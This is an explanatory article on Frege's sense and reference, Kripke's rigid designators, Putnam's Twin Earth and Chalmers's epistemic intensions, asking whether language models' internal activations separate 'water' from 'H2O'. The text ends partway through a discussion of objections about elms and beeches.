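# Do language models track distinct senses of co-referring terms such as "water" and "H2O"?

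## What do sense and reference mean, and what is inside a language model?

Sense and reference are two parts of a term's meaning. A term's reference is the thing or kind in the world that it picks out, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. Gottlob Frege, a German logician of the late nineteenth century, drew the distinction to explain how a competent speaker can understand two terms without knowing that they name the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" are a standard modern example. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both terms fluently, but it is an open question whether they separate the terms by sense, as a person does, or only react to two different strings of characters.

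### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" is an old name for a bright body in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" is an old name for a bright body in the morning sky. Both names refer to the planet Venus. Anyone can accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" without observing the sky, but it took astronomical observation to establish that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. Yet if a name contributed only the planet it refers to, the two sentences would have the same meaning, and nobody could learn more from one than from the other.

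"Water is water" and "water is H2O" raise the same problem. A person can drink water and wash in it every day, and learn from a textbook that an H2O molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, without realising that H2O is what comes out of the tap. That person would learn something from being told that water is H2O, but not from being told that water is water.

Frege answered that the terms share a reference but differ in sense. In *The Foundations of Two-Dimensional Semantics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2004) says that two terms have the same sense exactly when the claim that they pick out the same thing is cognitively insignificant, meaning roughly that a rational thinker can know it trivially. The cognitive significance of a term is the difference it makes to what a thinker can learn or infer. A rational thinker can't know trivially that water is H2O, so "water" and "H2O"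 differ in sense. This test defines when senses differ but not what a sense is, and Chalmers concedes that senses are "elusive". Much of the later work consists of attempts to replace them with something better defined.

### Why possible worlds do not settle it

Rudolf Carnap, another logician, made the best-known attempt in 1947. A possible world is a way the world could have been. Philosophers now usually define a term's *intension* as the function that gives, for each possible world, what the term picks out there. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, illustrates the idea with two terms from W. V. Quine, "cordate" (creature with a heart) and "renate" (creature with a kidney). If, as is usually assumed, every actual creature with one organ has the other, the terms pick out the same animals. But in some possible worlds, some creatures have hearts and no kidneys, so the terms have different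 intensions and, it seems, different meanings.

Intensions could then serve as senses if a truth is necessary (true in every possible world) exactly when people can know it *a priori*, without relying on experience. This assumption goes back at least to Kant. Chemists needed experience to find out that water is H2O, so under this assumption that truth is not necessary. "Water" and "H2O" would therefore refer to different things in some possible world, which means their intensions would differ.

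Saul Kripke rejected the Kantian assumption in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970. He argued that ordinary names are *rigid designators*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines such a term as one that picks out the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never picks out anything else. Kripke argued that we don't describe a situation in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus by imagining people who give those names to two different planets, because these people merely use the words differently. When we describe their situation in our own language, both names still refer to Venus, and Venus is identical to itself in every world. So if Hesperus is Phosphorus, it is so in every possible world, even though people had to observe the sky to find that out.

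Kripke extended the argument to terms for natural kinds. People first identified water by its feel, its look and perhaps its taste. Kripke argued that a substance with all these properties but a completely different atomic structure would be "fool's water", just as iron pyrites is fool's gold. He held that this is true whether the substance is actually found or exists only in another possible world. The familiar properties of water fix what the word refers to but do not define it. Since water is actually H2O, there is no possible world in which water is something else.

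Most people feel some resistance here, since it seems that water might have turned out to be another compound. Kripke separated two things that "might" can express. Before anyone had proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians could say that it might turn out true and might turn out false. They were reporting their own ignorance, and whichever way it went, the answer would be necessary. In the Hesperus case Kripke granted something stronger: a person could have had evidence indistinguishable from ours and yet have been looking at two different planets. That situation is possible. Kripke denied only that it is a situation in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. (The *epistemic intensions* of two-dimensional semantics, which come in the next section, put situations of this kind to use.)

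The damage to Carnap's project is easy to write down. Let $I_t(w)$ be what term $t$ picks out in possible world $w$. If Kripke is right, then for every world $w$ that contains the substance,

$$I_{\text{water}}(w) = I_{\text{H2O}}(w) = \text{H2O}.$$

Two functions that give the same output for every input are the same function, so "water" and "H2O" have the same intension. Intension therefore can't explain why "water is water" is trivial while "water is H2O" is informative.

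| Pair of terms | Same reference in the actual world? | Same reference in every possible world? | Can people know this without experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bachelor / unmarried man | yes | yes | yes |
| cordate / renate | yes | no | no |
| Hesperus / Phosphorus | yes | yes | no |
| water / H2O | yes | yes | no |

Ordinary intensions sort the pairs by the third column. Frege needed something that sorts them by the fourth.

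### Twin Earth

Kripke's cases have one reference and two senses, whereas Hilary Putnam described a case with one state of mind and two references. He published an early version (Putnam, 1973) and developed it at length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, down to people who speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ, instead of H2O. In ordinary conditions nobody could tell the two liquids apart.

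In 1750, nobody on either planet could do the chemistry needed to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth at that time, and they are duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Yet Oscar1's word "water" refers to H2O and Oscar2's refers to XYZ. Nothing in their minds accounts for the difference, so Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head". He argues that a speaker who points at a glass and calls the contents "water" means whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff the community calls by that name. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of science, but the answer determines what the word refers to even while nobody knows it.

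Philosophers now distinguish *narrow* content, which depends only on a system's internal states, from *wide* content, which also depends on its surroundings. The two Oscars' thoughts have the same narrow content but different wide content. This also challenges Frege's view that a sense both explains cognitive significance and determines reference. Both Oscars think of their local liquid in the same way but refer to different liquids, so if senses are in the head, they cannot determine reference alone.

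Putnam later moved away from Kripke's claims about necessity. A more recent paper, *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam cannot justify his own verdict about Twin Earth without those claims. It also rejects Kripke's view of kinds as inconsistent with how scientists actually classify things. If that is correct, "water" and "H2O" may not share an intension. The puzzle would remain, though, because "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" raise it without any chemistry.

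Putnam's argument implies that an investigator could not determine what a language model's words refer to just by reading every number inside it. Those numbers might reveal only whether the model handles two terms for the same thing differently, and what kind of difference it is.

### How "water" and "H2O" enter a model

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, an attempt to interpret these programs with the tools of Frege and Bertrand Russell, gives the basic formula. The probability of a whole sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is a product of such steps:

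$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the predictions more accurate.

The pieces are *tokens*: words, parts of words or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text and gives each token an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, or list of numbers, in a table. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that most tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones. "Water" is common enough that it will usually be a single token. Formulas are more likely to be split, and different tokenizers split them differently. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits H2SO4, sulphuric acid, into "H", "2", "SO" and "4", while the BLOOM model's tokenizer produces "H2"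 and "SO4". A tokenizer that separates letters from digits, as GPT-4o's does here, would presumably split "H2O" into "H", "2" and "O".

So the model receives one vector for "water" and perhaps three for "H2O", and the ID numbers don't show that both terms name the same substance. Many tokenizers also give a word a separate token when it is capitalized or follows a space, so "Water" and "water" can have unrelated ID numbers even though they have the same sense.

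From here the vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, often dozens of them. The numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token are that token's *activation* at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next (leaving out some rescaling) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

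Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation from the layer below. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on each position separately, transforming the information there and often supplying stored facts. Each layer adds both terms to the activation it receives.

A model that generates text from left to right computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it. When "H2O" is split into three tokens, the activations for "H" and "2" are therefore the same whether the formula turns out to be for water or sulphuric acid. Attention can combine the parts only at "O", so the model can't represent the substance before then. "Water" has no such delay, though its activation also depends on the words before it. For example, it is a noun after "a glass of" and a verb after "she forgot to". A researcher comparing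 the two terms has to choose which token and layer to examine, and a careless choice will produce differences that reflect only spelling.

Training adds another kind of difference. Schüle traces the use of vectors for words to the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Water" often appears in text about rivers, bills and thirst, while "H2O" appears in text about molecules and reactions. A model trained on such text would probably give the terms somewhat different activations even if their spelling had no effect. It is much harder to say whether a difference in context amounts to a difference in sense. The contexts in which a term appears surely reflect how people think of the thing it names, but they also reflect register, since chemists and plumbers write differently whatever the subject.

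### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers look for *features* in a model's activations. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable thing, such as the colour blue or water. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes what the model does about that thing. If one feature were active both on "water" and on the last token of "H2O", that would suggest that the model encodes their common reference. Other features, such as one for chemical notation, might be active on only one of the terms. Barez and colleagues add that a feature found for a concept may be only one of several ways in which the model encodes it, so finding a shared feature does not rule out separate ones.

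A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations. A probe trained on activations from thousands of sentences, half with "water" and half with "H2O", would almost certainly be good at predicting which term was in the sentence. The two terms begin as different vectors, and each layer adds to those vectors rather than replacing them, so a good score might mean only that traces of the spelling remain. More generally, a probe can detect information in the activations that the model never uses.

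Researchers use *interventions* to find out which information in the activations the model uses. They change the activations and see how the output changes. For example, one could copy the activation from the end of "H2O" in one sentence, write it over the activation of "water" in another, and let the model continue the text. If the continuation is then less about swimming and more about molecules, the copied activation carried something that affects the model's behaviour. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have several mechanisms for the same job and the experiment may have disturbed only one of them. Even a clear effect would not show whether the copied activation carried a sense or just a tone.

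### One question or three?

Asking whether a language model tracks the senses of "water" and "H2O" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

A language model must treat "water" and "H2O" differently in some respect, because their tokens differ. The difference can also affect its answers, but this happens even with notations that nobody would call different in sense. Different treatment alone therefore doesn't show that a model tracks distinct senses. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that were alike in almost everything but their tokenizers, and tested them on questions in various notations. When asked about the unit "cubic meters" in plain notation, all fourteen correctly answered "volume". Eight did so when the unit was written in LaTeX, a typesetting code common in science, and only two when the LaTeX had an extra pair of braces. Larger models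 trained for far longer were only modestly more robust on the benchmark as a whole.

To count as a difference in sense, the difference between "water" and "H2O" in a model should correspond to what a thinker could learn or infer from one term but not the other. It should persist when only the spelling varies, so that "dihydrogen monoxide" goes with "H2O" and "Water" with "water". It should also affect how the model interprets reports about other people's beliefs, where swapping the terms can make a true report false. The terms can differ in sense even for a model that knows water is H2O. Nearly all of the small models tested by Altıntaş and colleagues could complete "The chemical formula for water is", one of the easy items in the test, and a chemist who knows the formula still has two senses for the one substance.

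Whether a model's two terms differ in sense or only in wording affects which beliefs we can attribute to it. Suppose a model's answers make it reasonable to say that it believes a glass contains water. If "water" and "H2O" differ only in wording for the model, it is equally correct to say that it believes the glass contains H2O. If they differ in sense, saying so is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

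## How does two-dimensional semantics tell "water" from "H2O"?

Two-dimensional semantics keeps Carnap's idea that a sense is a function from possibilities to things, but it gives every term two such functions. The *subjunctive intension* is the ordinary intension that Kripke's argument concerned, and "water" and "H2O" share it. The added function, the *epistemic intension*, differs between them. Both functions can run over the same possible worlds, but they give different results because there are two ways of thinking about a world.

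### One world, two questions

Take Twin Earth, where the lakes and seas contain XYZ, and suppose that a laboratory there also keeps a flask of H2O.

Taking the world as *counterfactual* means asking what would have been the case if the world had been like that, while keeping fixed what people know about the actual world, including that its lakes contain H2O. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the lakes would then have contained a liquid that only resembled water, and the only water would have been in the flask.

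We can also take the world as *actual*, which means asking what is the case if our own world is like that. Suppose that every chemist so far has made the same mistake, and that the liquid in our lakes and seas is XYZ and always has been. The sensible conclusion is that water is XYZ and the flask contains some other compound, rather than that nobody has ever drunk water.

English marks the difference with the form of the verb. Someone who has just received a letter can safely say "if Anna didn't post it, somebody else did", but it doesn't follow that if Anna hadn't posted it, somebody else would have. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, draws the same contrast for water. We should accept "if XYZ fills the lakes, water is XYZ". But on the view that Kripke and Putnam share, we should reject "if XYZ had filled the lakes, water would have been XYZ". What people know about the actual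 world affects how they describe a counterfactual one, but they set that knowledge aside when they take a world as actual.

"Hesperus" works the same way. If the bright object in the evening sky is a satellite of the Earth, then Hesperus is a satellite. But if a satellite had been the bright object in the evening sky, Hesperus would still have been Venus.

### Scenarios

A *scenario* is a complete way the actual world might turn out to be, for all one can know by reasoning alone. This includes more than people usually count as possible "for all they know", because it sets aside empirical evidence. "Water is XYZ" therefore remains possible, even though chemists know it is false. But the reasoning can be of any length, so a false mathematical claim is impossible even if its refutation is too long for any human to follow.

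A possible world is nearly detailed enough to serve as a scenario, but it doesn't specify the thinker's place in it. In a world with two inhabited planets, one with H2O in its lakes and the other with XYZ, someone who knew every objective fact still couldn't say what water is without knowing which planet they were on. Chalmers therefore uses *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked, like the arrow on a map that shows where the reader is standing.

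To reason about a scenario, a thinker needs a description of it, and the wording affects what they can conclude. For example, "XYZ is not water" is true of Twin Earth taken as counterfactual, but if the description included that sentence, nobody could conclude from it that water is XYZ. Chalmers therefore allows only words that behave the same way whether a world is taken as actual or as counterfactual, such as "philosopher", "friend" and "cause", together with "I" and "now" to mark the centre. This excludes names and natural-kind terms. He admits that he has no precise definition of the permitted vocabulary.

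The description must also be complete, meaning that reasoning from it could settle any remaining question. Chalmers and fellow philosopher Frank Jackson have argued that four ingredients would be enough for the actual world: all the truths of microphysics, all the truths about conscious experience, the thinker's own place and time, and a statement that there is nothing else. The framework requires only that some fairly small vocabulary is enough, so it could work with a different list.

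### The epistemic intension

Let $D_W$ be the complete description of scenario $W$. The epistemic intension of a sentence $S$, written $E_S$, is the function defined by

$$E_S(W) = \text{true} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad D_W \supset S \ \text{ is knowable by reasoning alone.}$$

The symbol $\supset$ is the logician's "if ... then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second false. The intension is false at $W$ when we can establish $D_W \supset \text{not-}S$ by reasoning alone. If we can establish neither that nor $D_W \supset S$ this way, perhaps because $S$ contains a vague word such as "tall", the intension is indeterminate at $W$.

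Let $S$ be "water is H2O" and let $W$ be Twin Earth, centred on someone who lives there. The description of $W$ gives the look, behaviour, composition and location of every substance around that person, without using the word "water". Someone who accepts it as a description of their own surroundings can work out that the clear liquid they drink and wash in is XYZ, and so that water is XYZ. They must then reject "water is H2O", so the epistemic intension of the sentence is false at Twin Earth. The same reasoning shows that it is true at Earth.

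The account depends heavily on the claim that this last step needs no further experience. Chalmers and Jackson argue for it on the grounds that chemists learned what water is from just this kind of information. If the step seemed to need one more empirical fact, one could add that fact to the description, leaving only reasoning to be done. The description must not include "water is H2O", since that would make the step trivial, but it seems that it can leave out the word "water" altogether.

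This account does not require a definition of "water". Chalmers treats descriptions of the word's epistemic intension, such as "the dominant clear, drinkable liquid around the person at the centre", as rough summaries that counterexamples will eventually defeat. The pattern of judgements about cases comes first. In an earlier book, he considered two such cases. If the lakes turned out to contain H2O and the oceans XYZ, we would probably say that both were water. If the liquid everywhere turned out to be 95 per cent one substance and 5 per cent another, we would probably say that only the main ingredient was water. A competent speaker can make these judgements without a formula that predicts them.

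The definition concerns what an ideal reasoner could establish from a complete description of a world, which no person could read or reason through. In practice, a short partial description is usually enough, as it was for Twin Earth.

A sentence's epistemic intension can differ from what a person should conclude on accepting that a scenario is actual. In one scenario, the person at the centre has taken a drug that ruins their ability to add. Someone who accepts that this is their own situation should arguably suspend judgement on whether 57 plus 46 is 103. But the sum is still correct and provable without experience, so its epistemic intension is true at that scenario, as it is at all others. Defining the intension by what the person should conclude would be simpler, and Chalmers regards this as a good rule of thumb and as a fallback for philosophers who doubt that anything is knowable by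 reasoning alone.

The definition also doesn't depend on what anyone in the scenario means by "water". Suppose people on another planet use the word "water" for steel. If I accept that my surroundings are like theirs, with steel in the girders and a clear liquid in the lakes, I should still conclude that water is the liquid. The scenario need not even contain speakers. For example, "There are no words" is true at a scenario without language, even though nobody there could say it.

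A single term $t$ also has an epistemic intension, whose value at $W$ is what $t$ is if $W$ is actual. More exactly, we find a permitted phrase that the description of $W$ shows to be equivalent to $t$, and take whatever that phrase picks out in $W$. The description of Twin Earth implies that water is the liquid that fills the lakes around the person at the centre. That liquid is XYZ, so $E_{\text{water}}(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{XYZ}$.

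### The subjunctive intension

The subjunctive intension of a sentence $S$ is true at a possible world $w$ exactly when $S$ would have been the case if $w$ had been the case. The subjunctive intension of a term $t$ maps $w$ to what $t$ would have been if $w$ had been the case. This is the function written earlier as $I_t(w)$. Subjunctive intensions need no centre, because the speaker's position in the actual world already fixes what words such as "I" refer to.

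The subjunctive intension of "water" depends on what water is in the actual world, so finding it takes chemistry. The epistemic intension can be found without chemistry, because the description of each scenario supplies that scenario's chemical facts.

### The two tables

With Earth and Twin Earth as rows, the results for worlds taken as actual are these:

| World taken as actual | "water" | "H2O" | "water is H2O" |
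|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | H2O | true |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | H2O | false |

The results for the same two worlds taken as counterfactual, given that the actual world is Earth, are these:

| World taken as counterfactual | "water" | "H2O" | "water is H2O" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | H2O | true |
| Twin Earth | H2O | H2O | true |

In the table for worlds taken as actual, the columns for "water" and "H2O" differ in the Twin Earth row, and one such row is enough to show that the terms have different epistemic intensions. In the table for counterfactual worlds, the two columns are the same, and if Kripke is right, they would stay the same if more worlds were added.

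Chalmers goes along with Kripke and Putnam about the counterfactual case, though he doesn't think they are obviously right. If they were wrong, and the XYZ in the lakes would have been water, the Twin Earth row for counterfactual worlds would change. The table for worlds taken as actual would stay the same, so the difference between "water" and "H2O" doesn't depend on Kripke's view of necessity.

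The framework gets its name from a function that combines both kinds of evaluation. It takes a pair of worlds $(V, W)$ and returns what water would have been in $W$ if $V$ is the actual world.

| If the actual world is ... | ... then on Earth, water would have been | ... and on Twin Earth, water would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ |

The Earth row of this grid is the subjunctive intension of "water". If the actual world had turned out to be Twin Earth, the subjunctive intension of "water" would have been the bottom row. The diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the same world fills both roles, has the same entries as the epistemic intension. For "H2O", every cell of the grid contains H2O.

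Chalmers warns against defining an epistemic intension as this diagonal, and uses two functions to show why. Let $f(x) = x^3$ and $g(x, y) = x^3 + \sin(x - y)$. Then $g(x, x) = f(x)$, because $\sin 0 = 0$, but cubing is still defined without the sine function. Similarly, one can read the epistemic intension off the grid's diagonal, but it is defined only in terms of what reasoning can establish, without reference to what might have been.

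### A simplification in the "H2O" column

The tables oversimplify by treating "H2O" as if it picked out the same compound in every scenario. "H2O" means a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and "hydrogen" and "oxygen" are natural kind terms like "water". In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers says one can argue that, for the same reason, the vocabulary of microphysics is unfit for describing scenarios. He proposes replacing its terms with an account of how the basic elements affect one another and our experience.

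"Hydrogen" must therefore have its own epistemic intension. Chemists identified hydrogen as a very light gas that burns in air long before they knew the structure of its atoms. In some scenarios, the gas with that history consists of particles very different from those our textbooks describe. If such a scenario is actual, those particles are hydrogen, and "H2O" refers to a compound that contains them. A more careful entry for "H2O" would be something like "the compound of two parts of whatever plays the role of hydrogen to one part of whatever plays the role of oxygen".

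The Twin Earth row is correct as it stands only if hydrogen and oxygen play the same roles on Twin Earth as on Earth. This requirement makes the epistemic intension of "H2O" harder to state, but it still differs from that of "water" as long as the lakes contain a different compound in some scenario. This is because "water" picks out the liquid in the lakes, whatever its composition, while "H2O" picks out anything with a particular composition, wherever it occurs.

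### The core thesis

Kripke's argument left Carnap's project without a link between intensions and what people can learn. Epistemic intensions are meant to restore it. Chalmers states the link as a *core thesis*: a sentence is knowable by reasoning alone exactly when its epistemic intension is true in every scenario. In symbols,

$$S \text{ is knowable by reasoning alone} \iff E_S(W) = \text{true for every scenario } W.$$

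From left to right, if reasoning alone can establish $S$, it can also establish "if $D_W$, then $S$" for any description $D_W$, since the condition makes no difference. So $S$ is true in every scenario.

For the right-to-left direction, suppose that reasoning alone cannot establish $S$. Then it cannot rule out not-$S$ either. We can add details compatible with not-$S$, one after another, until no question remains open. This gives a complete description of a way the world might turn out to be, which is a scenario at which $S$ is false. Twin Earth is such a scenario for "water is H2O".

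This second half of the argument assumes that a scenario exists for every complete description that reasoning can't exclude. Philosophers dispute whether there are enough possible worlds for this. Some theists hold that God exists in every possible world but that nobody can prove it by reasoning alone. On their view, reasoning can't exclude the hypothesis "there is no God", but it is true in no possible world, so the core thesis fails if scenarios are centred possible worlds. Chalmers rejects such views, but he also offers a way to avoid the problem by building scenarios directly out of complete descriptions in an idealised language. This provides a scenario in which God doesn't exist, even if no such world is possible.

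The thesis implies that "A" and "B" have the same epistemic intension exactly when reasoning alone can establish that A is B. This test is similar to Frege's, under which two terms have the same sense when it is trivial that they pick out the same thing, but it is less demanding because reasoning can establish many things that are far from trivial. "Water" and "H2O" differ under both tests, since reasoning alone cannot establish that water is H2O.

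We can also use the two intensions to sort sentences by whether they are necessary and whether people can know them without experience. The third example below comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip.

| Sentence | Epistemic intension true in every scenario? | Subjunctive intension true in every possible world? |
|---|---|---|
| All bachelors are unmarried | yes | yes |
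| Water is H2O | no | yes |
| If one person invented the zip, Julius did | yes | no |
| There is water in my pool | no | no |

The "Julius" sentence is the reverse of "water is H2O". Anyone who understands how Evans introduced the name can know it is true, but someone other than Julius might have invented the zip.

Chalmers concedes that the link between epistemic intensions and reasoning holds largely by definition. Epistemic intensions are defined in terms of what reasoning can establish, so the difference between those of "water" and "H2O" is hardly an independent explanation of why "water is H2O" is informative. The intensions do add detail by specifying the circumstances in which the two terms would refer to different things, and the judgements that someone who understands both terms ought to make in each.

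### Whose intension?

Chalmers assigns epistemic intensions to particular uses of a word, so the English word "water" need not have just one. He does this because two competent speakers can connect the same word to the rest of what they think in different ways. His example is the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who used "Neptune" as a name for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier could know without further observation that if Neptune exists, it disturbs the orbit of Uranus. If his wife picked up the name from him without learning about Uranus, she could not work this out by reasoning alone. In each scenario, his use of "Neptune" picks out whatever disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while hers picks out roughly whatever her husband calls "Neptune".

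Two names can also have the same epistemic intension for one speaker and different ones for another. William Smith's wife might use "Bill Smith" and "William Smith" interchangeably, so it is trivial for her that Bill Smith is William Smith. A colleague who met him under each name on separate occasions could be surprised to learn this. The two names have the same subjunctive intension for both speakers. Whether two terms differ in epistemic intension therefore has to be established for each speaker, and dictionary definitions are not enough to do this.

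### Why epistemic intensions are narrow content

If content is narrow, Oscar1 on Earth and his duplicate Oscar2 on Twin Earth must share it (ignoring the difference between the liquids in their bodies). Subjunctive intensions are therefore not narrow, because Oscar1's "water" picks out H2O in every possible world, while Oscar2's picks out XYZ.

To show that epistemic intensions pass, Chalmers compares the two thinkers across several scenarios. Suppose that each thinks "there is water in my pool".

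- In one scenario, the lakes and the pool both contain H2O. Oscar1 should accept his thought if this scenario is actual, and so should Oscar2, because in each case the pool contains the same liquid as the lakes.
- In another, the lakes and the pool both contain XYZ. Again both should accept.
- In a third, the lakes contain XYZ but the pool contains only a little H2O. Both should now reject the thought, including Oscar1, whose word "water" in fact refers to H2O.

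The two thoughts also have the same truth value in every other scenario, so they have the same epistemic intension. A brain in a vat that was an internal duplicate of Oscar1 would have a thought with that intension too, since it could consider the same hypotheses and draw the same conclusions.

The general argument has two premises. The first is that if reasoning alone can justify a thought, it can justify the corresponding thought of any internal duplicate of the thinker. The second is that duplicates who consider the same scenario consider the same hypothesis, because the scenario's description contains no words like "water" whose reference depends on where the thinker lives. So whatever a scenario implies for one duplicate, it implies for the other. Chalmers offers the first premise more as an observation than as something proved. Someone who thinks a thinker's surroundings partly determine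 what reasoning can justify will not accept it.

If the argument works, it removes part of the difficulty that Putnam raised. The two Oscars have the same function in their heads, and it yields different references because it takes different centred worlds as input:

$$E_{\text{water}}(\text{Earth, Oscar1}) = \text{H2O}, \qquad E_{\text{water}}(\text{Twin Earth, Oscar2}) = \text{XYZ}.$$

So something internal can still determine what the reference is, once the surroundings are given.

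Another of Putnam's examples is a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. The words "elm" and "beech" refer to different trees even when this speaker uses them, and nothing the speaker knows about trees explains why. Chalmers replies that the speaker uses the words *deferentially*, intending to mean by them what other people mean. The epistemic intension of "elm" then picks out roughly whatever the people around the centre call "elm", and that of "beech" whatever they call "beech". Both intensions are internal, and they differ, but the difference consists only of two strings of letters and a willingness to follow other people's use of them. It is therefore much closer to a difference in spelling than the difference between "water" and "H2O" is, at least for a speaker who knows what "water" and "H2O" are each used for.

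### Other versions of the framework

Other philosophers have used two-dimensional tools but interpreted them differently from Chalmers. The differences are easiest to see by comparing how each version analyzes "water is H2O". The readings here are mostly Chalmers's.

David Kaplan devised his version for words such as "I" and "now". A word's *character* is a rule that determines what the word contributes to what the speaker says in each context. The character of "I", for example, picks out whoever is speaking. But Kaplan held that names and natural kind terms have a constant character, so the English word "water" contributes the same substance in every context. "Water is H2O" is then true in every context, and character can't explain why anyone needs to learn it.

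Robert Stalnaker's *diagonal proposition* distinguishes "water" from "H2O", but it also distinguishes any other two terms with different spellings, so it is no guide to sense. An utterance's diagonal proposition is true in a world containing that utterance if what the utterance means in that world is true there. Because words can have completely different meanings in other worlds, even "1+1=2" is false in some of them, such as one where people use "1" for three and "2" for seven. Similarly, for any two terms with different spellings, there is a world in which people use them for different things. Stalnaker at first linked diagonal propositions to what people can know without experience, but later withdrew the claim. Diagonal propositions are still useful for describing a listener who isn't sure what a speaker's words mean.

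In Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone's system of logical operators, "actually P" is true in any world exactly when P is true in the actual one. Their combined operator "fixedly actually" tests whether a sentence is true at every world when that same world is treated as the actual one. "P if and only if actually P" passes this test, although it is false in some counterfactual worlds whenever P is contingent. They tentatively suggested that "water" might be short for something like "the actual watery stuff around here". If so, "water is H2O" fails the test, as it should if the test is to reflect what people must learn from experience. But they didn't extend this treatment to ordinary proper names, so "Cicero is Tully" passes even though someone could be surprised to learn it. The test is defined without reference to what a thinker can work out, and its result depends on whether the sentence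 contains a hidden "actually".

Jackson's version is the closest to Chalmers's. His *A-intension* gives what a term applies to in each world if that world is actual, and his *C-intension* gives what it applies to in each world if that world is counterfactual. Jackson says little about how to evaluate A-intensions, and he once explains them by what a sentence "might have expressed", which sounds more like Stalnaker's view. Because Jackson wants A-intensions to reflect what people can know without experience, Chalmers concludes that they are best understood as epistemic intensions.

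## Are epistemic intensions what makes two concepts different?

"Water" and "H2O" differ in epistemic intension, meaning that they pick out different things in some scenarios taken as actual. A further claim is that this difference is why a thinker has two concepts, WATER and H2O, instead of one. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words.) If this is right, two concepts should differ exactly when their epistemic intensions do. Critics have looked for counterexamples and have also questioned whether terms have epistemic intensions at all.

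### Triangles and arithmetic

An equilateral triangle has three equal sides, and an equiangular triangle has three equal angles. The two terms make trouble in four steps.

1. Reasoning alone can establish that a triangle is equilateral exactly when it is equiangular.
2. Terms have the same epistemic intension when reasoning alone can establish that they apply to the same things, so these two terms have the same one.
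3. A pupil who understands both terms but hasn't seen the proof can be sure that a road sign is an equilateral triangle and still wonder whether it is equiangular.
4. The terms therefore differ in cognitive significance, and epistemic intensions can't explain why.

Chalmers grants that ideal reasoning erases differences of this kind. His reply is that the sense of a complex expression is a *structured intension*, built from the intensions of its parts in their logical order. The two terms then come apart, because "side" and "angle" have different intensions:

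$$\langle E_{\text{equal}}, E_{\text{side}}, E_{\text{triangle}} \rangle \neq \langle E_{\text{equal}}, E_{\text{angle}}, E_{\text{triangle}} \rangle .$$

His own example is "77 × 33" and "2541", which name one number but have different parts.

The philosopher Jason Stanley, in *Constructing Meanings*, answers that a proof could also connect two terms that have no parts. Erwin Schrödinger proved that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two formulations of quantum theory, are mathematically equivalent. Suppose the proof also equated a basic operator of one theory with a basic operator of the other, and physicists had a simple word for each. The equation would be a real discovery, but the two words would have the same epistemic intension and no internal structure to distinguish them. Stanley thinks that whether a discovery comes from a laboratory or a proof makes no difference to its cognitive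 significance, so a theory that explains only laboratory discoveries fails to capture what the two kinds have in common.

Chalmers doubts that there are such pairs. He says that if someone introduces "Num" as a name for 77 × 33, "Num" arguably has a hidden structure. Stanley asks for a principle that tells us when a simple word has hidden parts, since otherwise one could invent them whenever the theory needed them. The lack of a principle also makes it hard to tell when a simple word and a phrase have the same sense. Chalmers (2002), in *On Sense and Intension*, finds it plausible that "Vixens are rare" and "Female foxes are rare" have the same sense. But "female fox" has two parts and "vixen" apparently has one, so their structured intensions differ unless "vixen" has hidden parts too.

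One could instead define a finer kind of intension that matches Frege's test exactly. Speaks (2007), in *More than you ever wanted to know about epistemic two-dimensionalism*, objects that the obvious definition would mention cognitive significance, so intensions defined that way couldn't explain it.

Chalmers's last resort is to say that there are many kinds of meaning and that epistemic intensions are a little coarser than Frege's senses. That is reasonable as a view of meaning, but it gives up half of the rule. A difference in epistemic intension can still be enough to make two concepts distinct, as with WATER and H2O, but concepts with the same epistemic intension may also be distinct.

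### Elms and beeches

Putnam's speaker can't tell an elm from a beech but can sensibly wonder whether elms are beeches, and so has two concepts. The objection is that these concepts should have the same epistemic intension. Epistemic intensions depend on a thinker's ability to say what a term picks out, given enough information about a scenario. This speaker knows only, say, that each tree is large and loses its leaves in autumn, which doesn't favour one tree over the other in any scenario.

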